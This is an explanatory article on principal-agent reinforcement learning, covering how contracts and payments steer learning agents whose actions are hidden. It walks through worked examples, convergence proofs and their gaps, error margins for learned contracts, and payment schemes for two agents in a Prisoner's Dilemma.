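# Principal-agent reinforcement learning: steering learning agents through contracts and payments

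## Paying an agent whose actions cannot be observed

Principal-agent reinforcement learning is a method for steering programs that learn from experience and pursue their own rewards. One party, the principal, wants a task done and offers payments for good results. The other, the agent, does the task, bears its cost, and chooses whatever earns it the most, including the payments. The method combines reinforcement learning with principal-agent theory. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where a reward is a number it receives after each move. Principal-agent theory is the part of economics that studies delegation, for instance from an employer to a worker.

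Researchers can usually change the behavior of a reinforcement-learning agent they own by rewriting its reward and retraining it. A shipping company whose booking agent deals with agents belonging to ports and customers cannot change what those other agents maximize. It can only offer payments that make the behavior it wants worthwhile for the other side. Because the payments are real money, the company wants them to be as small as possible while still producing that behavior.

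Dima Ivanov, Paul Dütting, Inbal Talgam-Cohen, Tonghan Wang and David Parkes describe the method in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a July 2024 preprint revised that October. In their model, the principal offers a new contract at every step of a long task. An algorithm alternates between improving the principal's behavior and the agent's, and an extended version of the model handles several agents at once. The paper does not seem to have appeared at a conference or in a journal since. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) cites it with its July 2024 date and no venue. This is weak evidence, because the same reference list gives only a November 2022 date for *Multi-Agent Contracts*, which appeared at a conference in 2023.

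### One action, one contract

The economics is easiest to see in a job with a single step. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) begins with a website owner who hires a designer through a freelancing platform. The owner benefits from the designer's work but cannot tell how hard the designer tried. Under a flat fee, the designer earns the same for careless work as for careful work. Economists call this problem moral hazard. The usual remedy is to pay for a result that the owner can see and that effort makes more likely, such as extra visitors or sales. This remedy is imperfect because a site's success also depends on luck.

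Bengt Holmström (1979) and Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1983) gave the problem its standard form. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that chooses from a list of actions, each with a cost. One action costs nothing, so the agent can always opt out. Each action leads to one of several outcomes with known probabilities, and each outcome is worth a certain amount to the principal. The principal sees the outcome but not the action, which is why economists call the action hidden. Before the agent acts, the principal offers a contract that lists a payment for each outcome.

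The agent's expected gain is the expected payment minus the cost of its action. The principal's expected gain is the expected value of the outcome minus the expected payment. When the two are added, the payment cancels, leaving the expected value of the outcome minus the cost of the action. So a contract affects both the size of this total, through the action it induces, and how the two sides split it.

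Two conventions matter later. The first, limited liability, is that payments are never negative, so money flows only from the principal to the agent. Without this rule, the principal could sell the project to the agent for a fixed fee. The agent would then keep all the gains and so choose the best action. That would solve the incentive problem in theory, but few freelancers could afford the fee. The second convention is that an agent with two equally good actions takes the one the principal prefers. This assumption changes little, because a tiny extra payment would have the same effect.

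Dütting and colleagues use a small example with three actions and three outcomes.

| | Chance of an outcome worth 0 | Chance of an outcome worth 1 | Chance of an outcome worth 7 | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 |

To find the best contract, the principal takes the actions one at a time and looks for the cheapest payments that would make the agent choose that action. Write q(i,j) for the probability of outcome j under action i, c(i) for the cost of action i, and t(j) for the payment after outcome j. For each action i the problem is then:

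minimize Σ q(i,j)·t(j), summing over the outcomes j

subject to Σ q(i,j)·t(j) − c(i) ≥ Σ q(k,j)·t(j) − c(k) for every other action k, and t(j) ≥ 0 for every outcome j.

The top line is the expected payment. The constraints require that action i leave the agent at least as well off as any alternative. Both are linear in the payments, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The principal solves one such program for each action, subtracts the expected payment from the expected value of that action's outcomes, and chooses the contract with the largest difference.

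In the example, action 1 costs nothing and brings nothing. To get action 2, the principal can pay 2 for the top outcome. The expected payment is 1, the expected worth is 4, and the principal keeps 3. Action 3 needs a payment of 3 for the top outcome. That comes to 2.5 in expectation against a worth of 6, so the principal keeps 3.5, and this is the best it can do. A payment of 2.4 would already cover the agent's cost of 2, but under that contract the agent would do better with action 2, which would net it 0.2. The principal has to pay enough to make hard work beat half-hearted work, and that is more than the hard work costs. (There are also actions that no contract can buy, namely those whose outcomes the agent could imitate by mixing other actions at a lower average cost.)

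The optimal contract pays 3 for the top outcome, which leaves the agent exactly indifferent between actions 2 and 3. If the cost of action 3 rises from 2 to 2.01, the agent switches to action 2 and the principal's gain drops from 3.5 to 2.5. Dütting and colleagues count this sensitivity among the main drawbacks of optimal contracts, along with their need for exact knowledge of costs and probabilities. A principal that has to learn these values from experience will always get them slightly wrong, so the sensitivity is a practical problem for any learned contract. A contract that gives the agent a fixed share of the proceeds is easier to understand, but it earns the principal at most 3 here.

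### A contract in every state

Most tasks take more than one step, and reinforcement learning usually models them as Markov decision processes (MDPs). In each state, the decision-maker picks an action, receives a reward, and moves to a next state by chance. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the process got there. A task with a fixed maximum number of steps has a finite horizon, and one run through it is an episode. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count; with γ = 1, they count as much as early ones.

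A policy is a rule that says what to do in each state. To compare moves, a learner estimates a Q-function, which gives the total future reward it can expect from making a given move in a given state and continuing from there. For the best possible policy, the Q-function satisfies a simple recursion, the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · (the average, over possible next states s′, of the highest Q(s′,a′))

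The value of a move is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next move. Q-learning estimates these values without knowing in advance how likely each outcome is. It starts with arbitrary estimates, and after each move it shifts that move's estimate toward the reward received plus the discounted best estimate for the new state. When there are too many states for a table, deep Q-learning uses a neural network to produce the estimates.

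Ivanov and colleagues build contracts into this model and call the result a principal-agent MDP. Each step runs in a fixed order. Both sides see the current state s. The principal offers a contract b. The agent, knowing s and b, chooses an action a. Chance then produces an outcome o, with odds that depend on s and a. The principal sees the outcome and pays b(o), but it does not see the action. Finally chance picks the next state, with odds that depend on s and o. The rewards for the step are:

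- for the agent, r(s,a) + b(o), where r(s,a) is negative if the action is costly;
- for the principal, rᵖ(s,o) − b(o), where rᵖ(s,o) is what the outcome is worth to it.

The agent's action affects the next state and the principal's reward only through the outcome. If it affected either one directly, the principal could infer something about the action from its own reward or from the next state.

The principal's policy assigns a contract to each state. The agent's policy takes both the state and the contract as input, so it includes a response to every contract the principal could offer, even those it never does. If the agent's policy is fixed, the principal faces an ordinary MDP in which the actions are contracts and the agent's responses are part of the environment. The agent also faces an ordinary MDP when the principal's policy is fixed, so standard reinforcement learning applies to either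 side.

### A three-state example

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the model with a two-step task that has a start state and two final states, left and right. The agent has the same two actions in every state. One action costs the agent 4/5 and yields outcome L with probability 0.9 and outcome R with probability 0.1. The other costs nothing and yields L with probability 0.1 and R with probability 0.9. In the start state, L leads to the left state and R leads to the right state. Each L is worth 14/9 to the principal, and each R is worth nothing. There is no discounting.

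Backward induction solves such a task by settling the last states first and then working back to the start. In either last state, suppose the principal pays x for L and nothing for R, since paying for R would only make the free action more attractive. The agent then expects to earn 0.9x − 0.8 from the costly action and 0.1x from the free one. It takes the costly action if 0.9x − 0.8 ≥ 0.1x, which means x must be at least 1. So the principal pays 1, and its expected gain is 0.9 × (14/9 − 1) = 0.5. If it paid nothing, the agent would take the free action, which leads to L only 10% of the time, and the principal's expected gain would be 0.1 × 14/9, or about 0.16.

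The agent's expected profit is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. A payment of 8/9 would exactly cover its expected cost of working, but the agent would then do better by idling, which would earn it about 0.09 by luck. The agent keeps its 0.1 because of limited liability. If the principal could charge as well as pay, it would pay 0.9 for L and charge 0.1 for R. The gap between the two outcomes would still be 1, so the agent would still work, but its expected profit would be zero.

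Both of the last states are worth 0.5 to the principal and 0.1 to the agent, so at the start neither side cares which one comes next. The first step is therefore the same problem again, and the principal again pays 1 for L. Over the whole task, the principal gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the agent gets 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

### Should the principal make threats?

This solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of policies in which each player does the best it can from every state onward, including states that play rarely reaches. The principal could do better if it could commit to a policy in advance. Suppose it announces that it will pay nothing in the right state, and the agent believes it. The right state is now worth 0 to the agent, while the left state is still worth 0.1. An L at the start therefore brings the agent a future gain of 0.1 on top of its payment, so the principal can cut that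 first payment from 1 to 0.9. The best result the principal can get by committing to a whole policy in advance is called a Stackelberg equilibrium.

Ivanov and colleagues calculate the principal's total under the threat as 0.9 × (14/9 − 0.9 + 0.5) = 1.04. They value the right state at zero for the principal, but an unpaid agent there takes the free action, which still yields L one time in ten. The state is therefore worth 0.1 × 14/9, or about 0.156, to the principal, who reaches it with probability 0.1. The correct total is about 1.056. Both totals exceed 1, so the conclusion stands.

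| | Subgame-perfect | With the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for L at the start | 1 | 0.9 |
| Payment for L in the left state | 1 | 1 |
| Payment for L in the right state | 1 | 0 |
| Principal's total | 1 | 1.056 |
| Agent's total | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Both together | 1.2 | 1.156 |

The threat halves the agent's gain and shrinks the pie, because whenever play reaches the right state a job worth doing goes undone.

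Even so, Ivanov and colleagues choose subgame perfection, for three reasons. First, an agent has good reason to doubt the principal's threat, because once play is in the right state, the principal would earn 0.5 by paying and only 0.156 by carrying out the threat. Second, subgame perfection tolerates mistakes. An agent that does exactly what the principal wants still lands in the right state one time in ten, and an agent that errs or explores lands there more often. Third, subgame perfection suits reinforcement learning, because each policy in the equilibrium solves its own MDP. By contrast, Matthias Gerstgrasser and Parkes had shown in 2023 that to learn a Stackelberg equilibrium, the principal must wait through long stretches of the agent's learning with little feedback.

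Of these, credibility looks weakest when both sides are software. A principal can publish its code, or use a "smart contract", a program that carries out an agreement automatically, often on a blockchain. The model also already relies on commitment, though only one step at a time, since it assumes that the principal pays after an L has arrived, when it would rather keep its money. The point about mistakes seems much stronger, since learning programs make a lot of them.

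*Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, gives the principal full power to commit. The principal and the agent both look ahead over a whole finite task, and each has private information about the state. The optimal policies depend on history because a principal that wants to punish an agent for an earlier action has to remember that action, and the current state may not record it. The difficulty is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task.

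To get around this, the algorithm keeps track of what the principal can still promise. For each point in the task, it computes the set of all pairs of future totals, one for the principal and one for the agent, that some policy could bring about when the agent acts in its own interest. This is feasible because the set depends only on the latest state and actions, so the algorithm can use one set for a vast number of histories. That step appears in an earlier version of the paper, a preprint by Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2023, revised 2024). The algorithm builds the sets backward from the last step. The principal then starts with the pair that is best for itself and, after each step, chooses a new pair that fits what has just happened. The result comes as close to optimal as the user likes, and the computation required grows only polynomially with the precision.

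In the 2024 revision of that preprint, Gan and colleagues list the contract-design work of Ivanov and colleagues among the models that theirs generalizes. However, their efficient algorithm requires both sides to learn the full history, including the agent's action, at the end of each step. Without that condition the problem is PSPACE-hard, so large cases are impractical to solve. The algorithm therefore does not apply when the principal never finds out what the agent did, which is the situation contracts are meant for. In the three-state example, a principal that did find out would still gain nothing from threats. It could pay exactly 0.8 for the costly action, which would leave the agent with no surplus in any state that the principal could threaten to take away. Ivanov and colleagues report the same for their model in general, where the subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Stackelberg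 equilibrium when the principal observes actions.

A principal that forgoes threats therefore loses at most what hidden actions let the agent keep. In the example, the threat raises the principal's total by 5.6 percent, and no threat could raise it by more than 20 percent, because the principal and agent have only 1.2 to divide. On a longer task, the gain could come closer to that limit, because an agent that expects to keep a little in each of many later states has more to lose.

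## Computing the contracts, and what is proved about convergence

You can solve the three-state example by hand with backward induction, but only if you know every probability, cost and reward in the task. A learning program usually starts without this information. Ivanov and colleagues therefore propose a loop that reaches the same result by alternating between the two players. They call it a meta-algorithm because it doesn't specify which method to use for each player's problem.

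1. Choose any contract for every state, for example one that pays nothing.
2. Hold these contracts fixed and find the agent's best response. The response covers every contract the principal could offer in a state, and it assumes that the principal will use the fixed contracts from the next step on.
3. Hold this response fixed and find the principal's best contract in every state.
4. Return to step 2 with the new contracts, and stop when they no longer change.

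In the three-state example, one round is enough when starting from zero payments. The agent expects nothing from either last state, so it requires a payment of 1 for L in every state. The principal offers that amount, and a second round changes nothing.

Starting from the threat is more instructive, with payments of 0.9 at the start, 1 in the left state and 0 in the right state. The agent's best response is to work for 0.9 at the start. The principal then drops the threat, because offering 1 in the right state earns it more than offering nothing. But it still offers 0.9 at the start, because it assumes the agent will respond as it did under the threat. The principal expects these contracts to earn it 1.09, a mistake it corrects in the second round. Without the threat, the agent would refuse to work for 0.9, and the principal would earn 0.566.

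| | Payment at the start | Payment in the left state | Payment in the right state | What the principal would really earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial contracts | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.056 |
| After round 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.566 |
| After round 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Why the loop reaches equilibrium

For a task with steps numbered from 0 to T, Ivanov and colleagues prove that the loop reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T+1 rounds, so at most two in the example. The proof works backward from the last step. Nothing follows that step, so the agent's best response there depends only on the contract offered. The first round therefore finds the agent's best response and the principal's best contract in every last state, whatever the initial contracts were. One step earlier, the agent's response depends only on the current offer and the contracts in the last states. Those contracts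 are now correct, so the second round settles this step too. Each further round settles at least one more step.

This procedure is effectively backward induction, except that every round updates the policies in all states at once, which ordinary reinforcement learning can do without a model of the task. The argument also holds without payments, for any finite game in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before replying. Gerstgrasser and Parkes had given an example in which a leader that learns against an instantly adapting follower fails to reach a Stackelberg equilibrium. The procedure in their example is essentially the same loop, and it finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium instead.

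The proof needs one repair, for cases where the principal is indifferent between contracts. Suppose an L in a last state is worth 9/8 to the principal instead of 14/9. Paying 1 then brings the principal 0.9 × (9/8 − 1) = 0.1125, and paying nothing brings it the same amount, 0.1 × 9/8 = 0.1125. But the agent gets 0.1 in the first case and nothing in the second. If the principal switches between the two contracts from one round to the next, the payment the agent requires at the start keeps changing, and the loop may never converge. A fixed rule for ties, such as always choosing the smaller payment, prevents this.

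Such ties also break the paper's lemma that each player's Q-function is the same in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. Let L be worth 9/8 in both last states and 14/9 at the start. In one equilibrium, the principal pays 1 on the left and nothing on the right. It can now credibly refuse to pay on the right because it earns the same either way. The agent then works at the start for 0.9, and the principal's total is about 0.70. In another equilibrium, the principal pays only on the right, the payment at the start rises to 1.1, and the principal's total is about 0.52. The paper argues that the principal could always reduce the contract the agent prefers until the agent no longer preferred it. That fails here because the agent won't work for less than 1 in the last states.

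Exact ties are rare when the numbers are arbitrary. Near-ties are more common, and they cause trouble for the paper's second theorem.

### The contraction claim

In their second theorem, Ivanov and colleagues state that each round applies a contraction to the principal's Q-function in the sup-norm, which measures the distance between two Q-functions as the largest gap between them over all states and contracts. A contraction shrinks the distance between any two inputs by at least some fixed factor. If the theorem held, every round would bring the principal's Q-function closer to its equilibrium values, and Ivanov and colleagues infer that a loop stopped early has still made progress toward equilibrium.

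By a standard result, the principal's Bellman operator, which updates every value once using the Bellman equation, is a contraction when the agent's response is fixed and the discount factor is below 1. But a full round also recomputes the agent's response, which depends on the contracts the principal currently ranks highest.

The proof for whole rounds has two weak steps. One is treating repeated application of the Bellman operator as linear. The operator contains a maximum, and the maximum of a sum need not equal the sum of the maxima. For example, if one Q-function gives two contracts the values 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1, each function has a maximum of 1, but their sum also has a maximum of 1, not 2.

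The other weak step relies on a converse of Banach's fixed-point theorem. Banach's theorem guarantees that repeating a contraction leads to a single fixed point from any start. Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2017) proved the converse in *A Converse to Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and its CLS Completeness*. Roughly, a continuous process that always converges to a single fixed point is a contraction under some measure of distance, but the theorem does not specify which one. The same paper discusses power iteration, a common method for finding a matrix's main eigenvector, which converges but is not a contraction in any of the usual norms, including the sup-norm.

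The three-state example refutes the claim, though Ivanov and colleagues do not use it this way. Suppose two Q-functions for the principal differ by at most a millionth everywhere. In the left state, both assign nearly equal values to payments of 0 and 1, but the first assigns a slightly higher value to 0 and the second to 1. In the right state, both assign the highest value to paying nothing. We then run one round from each.

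With the first function, the agent expects nothing from either last state, so at the start it works only for 1 or more. With the second, the left state is worth 0.1 to the agent, so it works for 0.9. Consider an offer of 0.95 at the start. The agent idles in the first case and works in the second. The principal's new value for this offer is therefore:

- 0.1 × (14/9 − 0.95) + 0.5 = 0.561 in the first case;
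- 0.9 × (14/9 − 0.95) + 0.5 = 1.045 in the second.

A gap of a millionth has grown to 0.48, and a discount factor of 0.9 would leave the size of the jump unchanged. So a round is not a contraction in the sup-norm, or even continuous. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that their converse theorem requires continuity, so it does not apply here.

The first theorem still holds, because its proof doesn't use the contraction. It also gives a weaker guarantee for early stopping, which is that after i rounds, the contracts in the last i steps are equilibrium contracts. The guarantee doesn't cover earlier steps, where the contracts can be much worse. In the table above, the first round lowers the principal's real earnings from 1.056 to 0.566, much farther from the equilibrium value of 1. If a task has a hundred steps and the loop stops after ten rounds, the last ten steps have equilibrium contracts,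 but the principal may still be misjudging the agent in the other ninety.

### Tasks without a last step

The proof works backward from the last step, so it does not apply to tasks that never end. Ivanov and colleagues show that the loop can fail on such tasks, using a counterexample with two states. In each state, the agent switches to the other with probability 10 percent if it stays idle and 90 percent if it makes an effort. Effort costs 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. The principal earns 1.5 whenever the state changes, and the discount factor is 0.9.

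The loop starts from zero payments, and the agent idles. The principal calculates that a payment of 1.25 for leaving the first state would be just enough to make effort worthwhile there, and offers it. (In the second state it would need to pay 2.5, which is too much.) But the agent now expects the same offer each time it is in the first state, and even an idle agent collects it one time in ten. That makes the first state a better place to stay, so 1.25 no longer persuades the agent to leave. The principal would now have to pay 1.652, which it decides is too much, so it goes back to offering nothing and the two rounds repeat forever.

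A better update rule would not help here, because the loop searches only among non-random contracts that stay the same at every visit to a state, and this game has no equilibrium in which the principal offers such contracts. If the agent expects a payment for leaving the first state at every visit, the principal must pay about 1.84 to make the agent work, more than the 1.5 that the principal earns from the move. If the agent expects nothing, 1.25 is enough and the principal wants to offer it. Paying for effort in the second state is too expensive in either case.

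Ivanov and colleagues prove that when the principal can observe actions, a single round starting from zero payments finds the equilibrium, whether or not the task has an end. The principal pays for the action itself, and pays exactly what the agent gives up by not taking its favorite action. The agent's total from every state is therefore the same as it would be without a principal, so the response it worked out against zero payments remains correct after the principal starts paying. When actions are hidden, the agent usually keeps a surplus, like the 0.1 in each state of the example. Changing a later contract can change that surplus, and therefore what the principal must pay for effort in every earlier step.

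### Learning the contracts from experience

To turn the loop into a learning program, Ivanov and colleagues have to deal with the number of possible contracts. Payments can take any non-negative values, so no table could hold the agent's response to every contract. They get around this by splitting the agent's Q-function in two:

agent's value of action a under contract b = expected payment from b after action a + Q̄(s,a)

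The second part, the truncated Q-function, is the agent's immediate reward plus everything it expects from later steps, including future payments, leaving out only the current payment. It needs only one number for each state and action, and given the outcome probabilities, the program can add the expected payment for any contract.

The principal's side gets a similar treatment. Its contractual Q-function gives, for each state and each action of the agent, the most the principal can earn in total if it gets the agent to take that action now. At the start of the three-state example, this is 1 for the costly action and about 0.656 for the free one. The principal recommends the action with the highest value and then looks for the cheapest contract that makes the agent follow the recommendation. It uses the one-step linear program again, with Q̄ in place of the negative cost, so the agent's prospects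 now enter the constraints. For a recommended action a* and any other action a, the constraint reads:

expected payment after a* + Q̄(s,a*) ≥ expected payment after a + Q̄(s,a)

At the start of the example, under the equilibrium contracts, Q̄ is −0.7 for the costly action and 0.1 for the free one. The expected payment has to make up the difference of 0.8. Since the costly action raises the chance of L by 0.8, the payment for L is 1. Under the threat, the values are −0.71 and 0.01, so the difference is 0.72 and the payment falls to 0.9.

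Two neural networks estimate the two Q-functions. Training repeats the following cycle many times:

- The principal's network picks an action to recommend, sometimes at random so as to explore. The program carries out that action and stores what happened.
- For a random batch of stored steps, the program solves the linear program for the current state and for the next one.
- It moves the principal's estimate toward the reward minus the payment, plus the discounted value of the next recommended action.
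- It moves the agent's estimate toward the agent's own reward, plus the discounted sum of the next expected payment and the next truncated value.

During training, the agent never has a chance to refuse. The code assumes that the contract works, because the linear program has made the recommended action the best one according to the current estimates. Both networks also change in every cycle, whereas the theorem assumes that each half of the loop finishes before the other begins. Ivanov and colleagues describe this as stopping both halves early. This speeds up training, but their proof does not cover it.

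The linear program needs two kinds of information that a principal may not have. The first is the agent's truncated Q-function, so the principal must have access to the agent's values during training. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a network designed for functions with sudden jumps could learn good contracts without such access, but they do not try it. The second is the outcome probabilities, which the main version takes as given. In a variant, a third network learned to predict outcomes from experience. This made no difference, but the variant was tested only in a task where the probabilities were the same in every state.

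### Related algorithms

In *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) study nearly the same model, with the next state as the outcome. When the task is known, they use backward induction, solving one linear program for every state and action at each step. When the task is unknown, they bound the principal's regret, which is its total loss while learning compared with using the best contracts from the start. If the principal knows the agent's costs, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero. For one-step tasks with unknown costs, regret grows with the number of episodes to the power 2/3. These bounds rest on the generous assumptions that the agent already knows the task and always responds optimally, and that the principal sees each action once it has paid. Ivanov and colleagues offer no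 such bound for their deep-learning version, which they built for tasks with far more states.

The threat in the three-state example shows that it matters whether the principal commits to all its contracts at the beginning of an episode, although Wu and colleagues say it does not. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat*, accordingly class the method as a search for subgame-perfect equilibrium. They show that finding the best advance commitment is NP-hard, and so probably impractical for large tasks, if each contract may depend only on the current state and step. The problem becomes easier when contracts may depend on the whole history, because the principal then only has to keep track of how much future gain it has promised the agent, as in the work of Gan and colleagues. Bollini and colleagues can compute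 near-optimal history-dependent contracts efficiently even though the principal never sees the agent's actions, provided that both sides see the state.

In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), Nassim Helou lets the principal and the agent both learn as they interact. The principal does not know the agent's values at the start, so it first estimates the payments needed to change the agent's actions, then uses them to steer it. If the agent learns well enough and explores enough, the average shortfall in the two players' combined reward goes to zero. The result does not cover hidden actions, because the principal pays for actions directly.

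## Testing learned contracts on one agent and on two

The agent in the program by Ivanov and colleagues cannot refuse during training, so good training results don't show that a learned contract will work. Even a small error in the payments can lead a real agent to choose differently.

In one of the last states of the three-state example, effort costs the agent 0.8 and the right payment for L is 1. If the learned estimate of that cost is 0.79, the linear program sets the payment at 0.79/0.8 = 0.9875. The agent would then earn 0.089 by working and 0.099 by idling, so it idles, and the principal's expected gain falls from 0.5 to 0.057. Overestimating the cost does little harm. With an estimate of 0.81, the payment is 1.0125, the agent works, and the principal's expected gain is still 0.489.

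Ivanov and colleagues therefore test their contracts in two phases. In the training phase, the principal learns with access to estimates of the agent's values. In the validation phase, it faces an agent it did not train with. For small tasks, this agent is an oracle, a program that calculates the exact best response to the contracts. For larger tasks, it is a new agent that learns from scratch.

### Paying a margin for error

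Overpaying a little costs much less than underpaying a little, so the natural defense is to add a small amount to every contract. Ivanov and colleagues call this nudging. Their linear program must make the recommended action better than every alternative by at least a margin ξ, instead of just equally good.

If each estimate of the agent's values is off by at most E, a margin of 2E is enough, because the estimate can be up to E too high for the recommended action and up to E too low for the alternative. In the example, two errors of 0.005 can turn a cost of 0.8 into 0.79, and a margin of 0.01 brings the payment back to 1. If the estimates were already correct, the margin costs the principal about 0.011.

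Proposition 4.1 of the paper turns this into a guarantee for the whole task:

principal's total ≥ optimum − 2·Σ γᵗ·δ(t) − (2/d)·Σ γᵗ·E(t), summing over the steps t

Here δ(t) is the largest error in learning the principal's values at step t, and E(t) is the agent's accumulated error from step t to the end. d measures how well outcomes reveal actions. Each action must have an outcome that is more likely under it than under any other action, and d is the smallest of these differences in probability. In the three-state example, effort raises the probability of L by 0.8 and idling raises the probability of R by 0.8, so d is 0.8. When d is small, a payment for the right outcome rewards the wrong actions almost as much, so the principal has to pay a lot to give the right action a small margin over the others.

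The guarantee weakens quickly as tasks get longer, because E(t) includes the errors of all later steps. With ten steps, no discounting, d = 0.8 and an error of 0.01 per step on each side, the guaranteed limit on the principal's loss is almost 1.6.

It also assumes that every action has an outcome of its own, which can be false even when there are at least as many outcomes as actions, the condition from which Ivanov and colleagues infer it. Suppose there are three actions, A, B and C, and three outcomes, x, y and z. A always leads to x, B always leads to y, and C leads to x or y with equal probability, so z never happens. A makes x likelier than C does, and B makes y likelier than C does, so C has no outcome of its own.

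The principal cannot always create a margin for C in some other way, either. Under any contract, the expected payment for C is the average of the payments for A and B. If A costs the agent nothing, B costs 2 and C costs 0.9, then C costs 0.1 less than the average of the other two, so no contract can make the agent prefer it by more than 0.1. Paying 2 for y achieves exactly that margin. If y is worth 2.2 to the principal and x is worth nothing, the principal should want C, but no nudge can guarantee that the agent chooses C once the agent's values are uncertain by more than 0.05. If C cost more than 1, no ordinary contract could make the agent choose it, as in a similar example in *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023).

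Even when every action has its own outcome, the bound fails near a tie between contracts. In the three-state example, let L be worth 14/9 at the start, 1.126 in the left state and 1.124 in the right state. In equilibrium, the principal pays 1 in the left state, which earns it only 0.0008 more than paying nothing, and it pays nothing in the right state. Because the agent expects to gain 0.1 in the left state, the principal can pay 0.9 at the start, and its total is about 0.703. Errors of 0.0005 in its estimates can lead it to pay nothing in the left state too. This barely lowers its payoff in that state, but the agent now has no reason to prefer going there. The payment at the start rises to 1, and the principal's total falls to about 0.613, a loss of 0.09 compared with the proposition's bound of 0.002. The proof relies on a result about ordinary MDPs, where a late mistake reduces the total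 only by what is lost at that point, but with contracts a late mistake can also raise the payment needed to induce effort earlier on.

*Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a sounder way to allow for error in tasks with a single step. It assumes that, among the actions that earn the agent within ε of its best, the agent takes the one that is worst for the principal. The method finds the best contract under this assumption by fixing two actions, the agent's true best and the worst one it might take instead, and solving a small set of linear programs for each such pair. Computation time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If all rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, the principal loses at most 2√ε − ε compared with facing an agent that always takes its best action, or 0.19 when ε is 0.01.

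This bound holds no matter how little the outcomes reveal about the agent's actions. The proof moves the payments partway toward a share of the principal's proceeds, which gives the agent a reason to avoid the actions that would hurt the principal most. The principal then only has to keep the agent away from bad actions, rather than on one particular action. Nobody seems to have extended the result to long tasks, where the agent's later gains also depend on the contracts.

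### One agent in a random tree

Ivanov and colleagues first tested their deep Q-learning program on a simulated project with ten stages. At each stage, the agent chooses between a free action and a costly one. The free action leads to a bad outcome with probability 0.9, and the costly action leads to a good outcome with the same probability. Every sequence of outcomes leads to a different state, so the project forms a tree with 1,023 states. The agent's costs and the principal's rewards vary randomly from state to state, with rewards about twice as large as costs on average. In equilibrium, the principal pays the agent to take the costly action in about 60 percent of states.

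They generated three such trees and trained the program five times on each. Each tree is small enough to solve exactly, so they could compare the learned contracts with the true equilibrium and test them against an oracle agent. The principal's total came within about 2 percent of the optimum without nudging. The agent's total differed from its equilibrium value by a similar absolute amount, in either direction.

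The principal recommended the right action in only about 90 percent of states. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that its mistakes were mostly in states that runs rarely reach or where little is at stake. This is plausible because half of the tree's states are in the final stage, and each run visits only one of those.

A 2 percent loss is still surprisingly small. If the errors in training were as often too low as too high, about half of the payments for effort would fall slightly short, and an exact agent would turn them down. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the loss to wrong recommendations and do not report how often the agent refused a right one. The test was also easy in some respects, because there were only two actions and their outcome probabilities were known and the same in every state. The program only had to learn the agent's values and its own.

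### Two agents and more than one equilibrium

With several agents, the principal offers each one a contract, and the payments depend on what all of them do. Ivanov and colleagues no longer hide the agents' actions from the principal in this setting. But it adds a new difficulty, because a set of contracts can leave the agents with more than one equilibrium. The convergence proof still holds if the agents always settle on the principal's preferred equilibrium, but agents that learn separately have no particular reason to do so.

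The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the problem. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect, and the first row of the table gives their payoffs.

| | Both defect | One defects, one cooperates | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 2 each | defector 4, cooperator 0 | 3 each |
| Principal pays 1 each for mutual cooperation | 2 each | defector 4, cooperator 0 | 4 each |
| Principal also promises 2 to a lone cooperator | 2 each | defector 4, cooperator 2 | 4 each |

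Without payments, each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Paying 1 to each agent when both cooperate makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to defection gets 4, no more than it gets by cooperating. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because an agent that expects the other to defect gets 2 by defecting and nothing by cooperating.

Promising 2 to a lone cooperator removes that risk. Cooperating is now at least as good as defecting whatever the other agent does, as Ivanov and colleagues require of a dominant-strategy contract. The promise adds no cost as long as both agents cooperate, so the principal still pays 2.

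The idea comes from Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, a paper first presented at a conference in 2003. They ask what it costs an outsider to steer a game by promising payments when it can't change the rules or charge anyone. They show that the cost is the sum of the most each agent could gain by departing from the desired behavior while everyone else sticks to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent could gain 1 by defecting on a cooperator, so the cost is 2.

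If the desired behavior is already an equilibrium, an outsider can bring it about without paying anything. In one example, two users choose between a fast server and a slow one, and each server runs at half speed if both pick it. The outsider promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast server, and promises the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. The first user now always prefers the fast server and the second always prefers the slow one, so they choose different servers and the outsider pays nothing. This works only if the outsider can see which servers the users choose and the users trust it to pay.

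Monderer and Tennenholtz also require a dominant action to be strictly better in at least one case. The payments in the last row of the table don't quite meet this requirement, because cooperating and defecting earn the same whether the opponent cooperates or defects. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium, although neither agent gains by defecting. Raising the promise to a lone cooperator from 2 to 2.01 makes cooperating strictly better against a defector, and still costs nothing when both cooperate.

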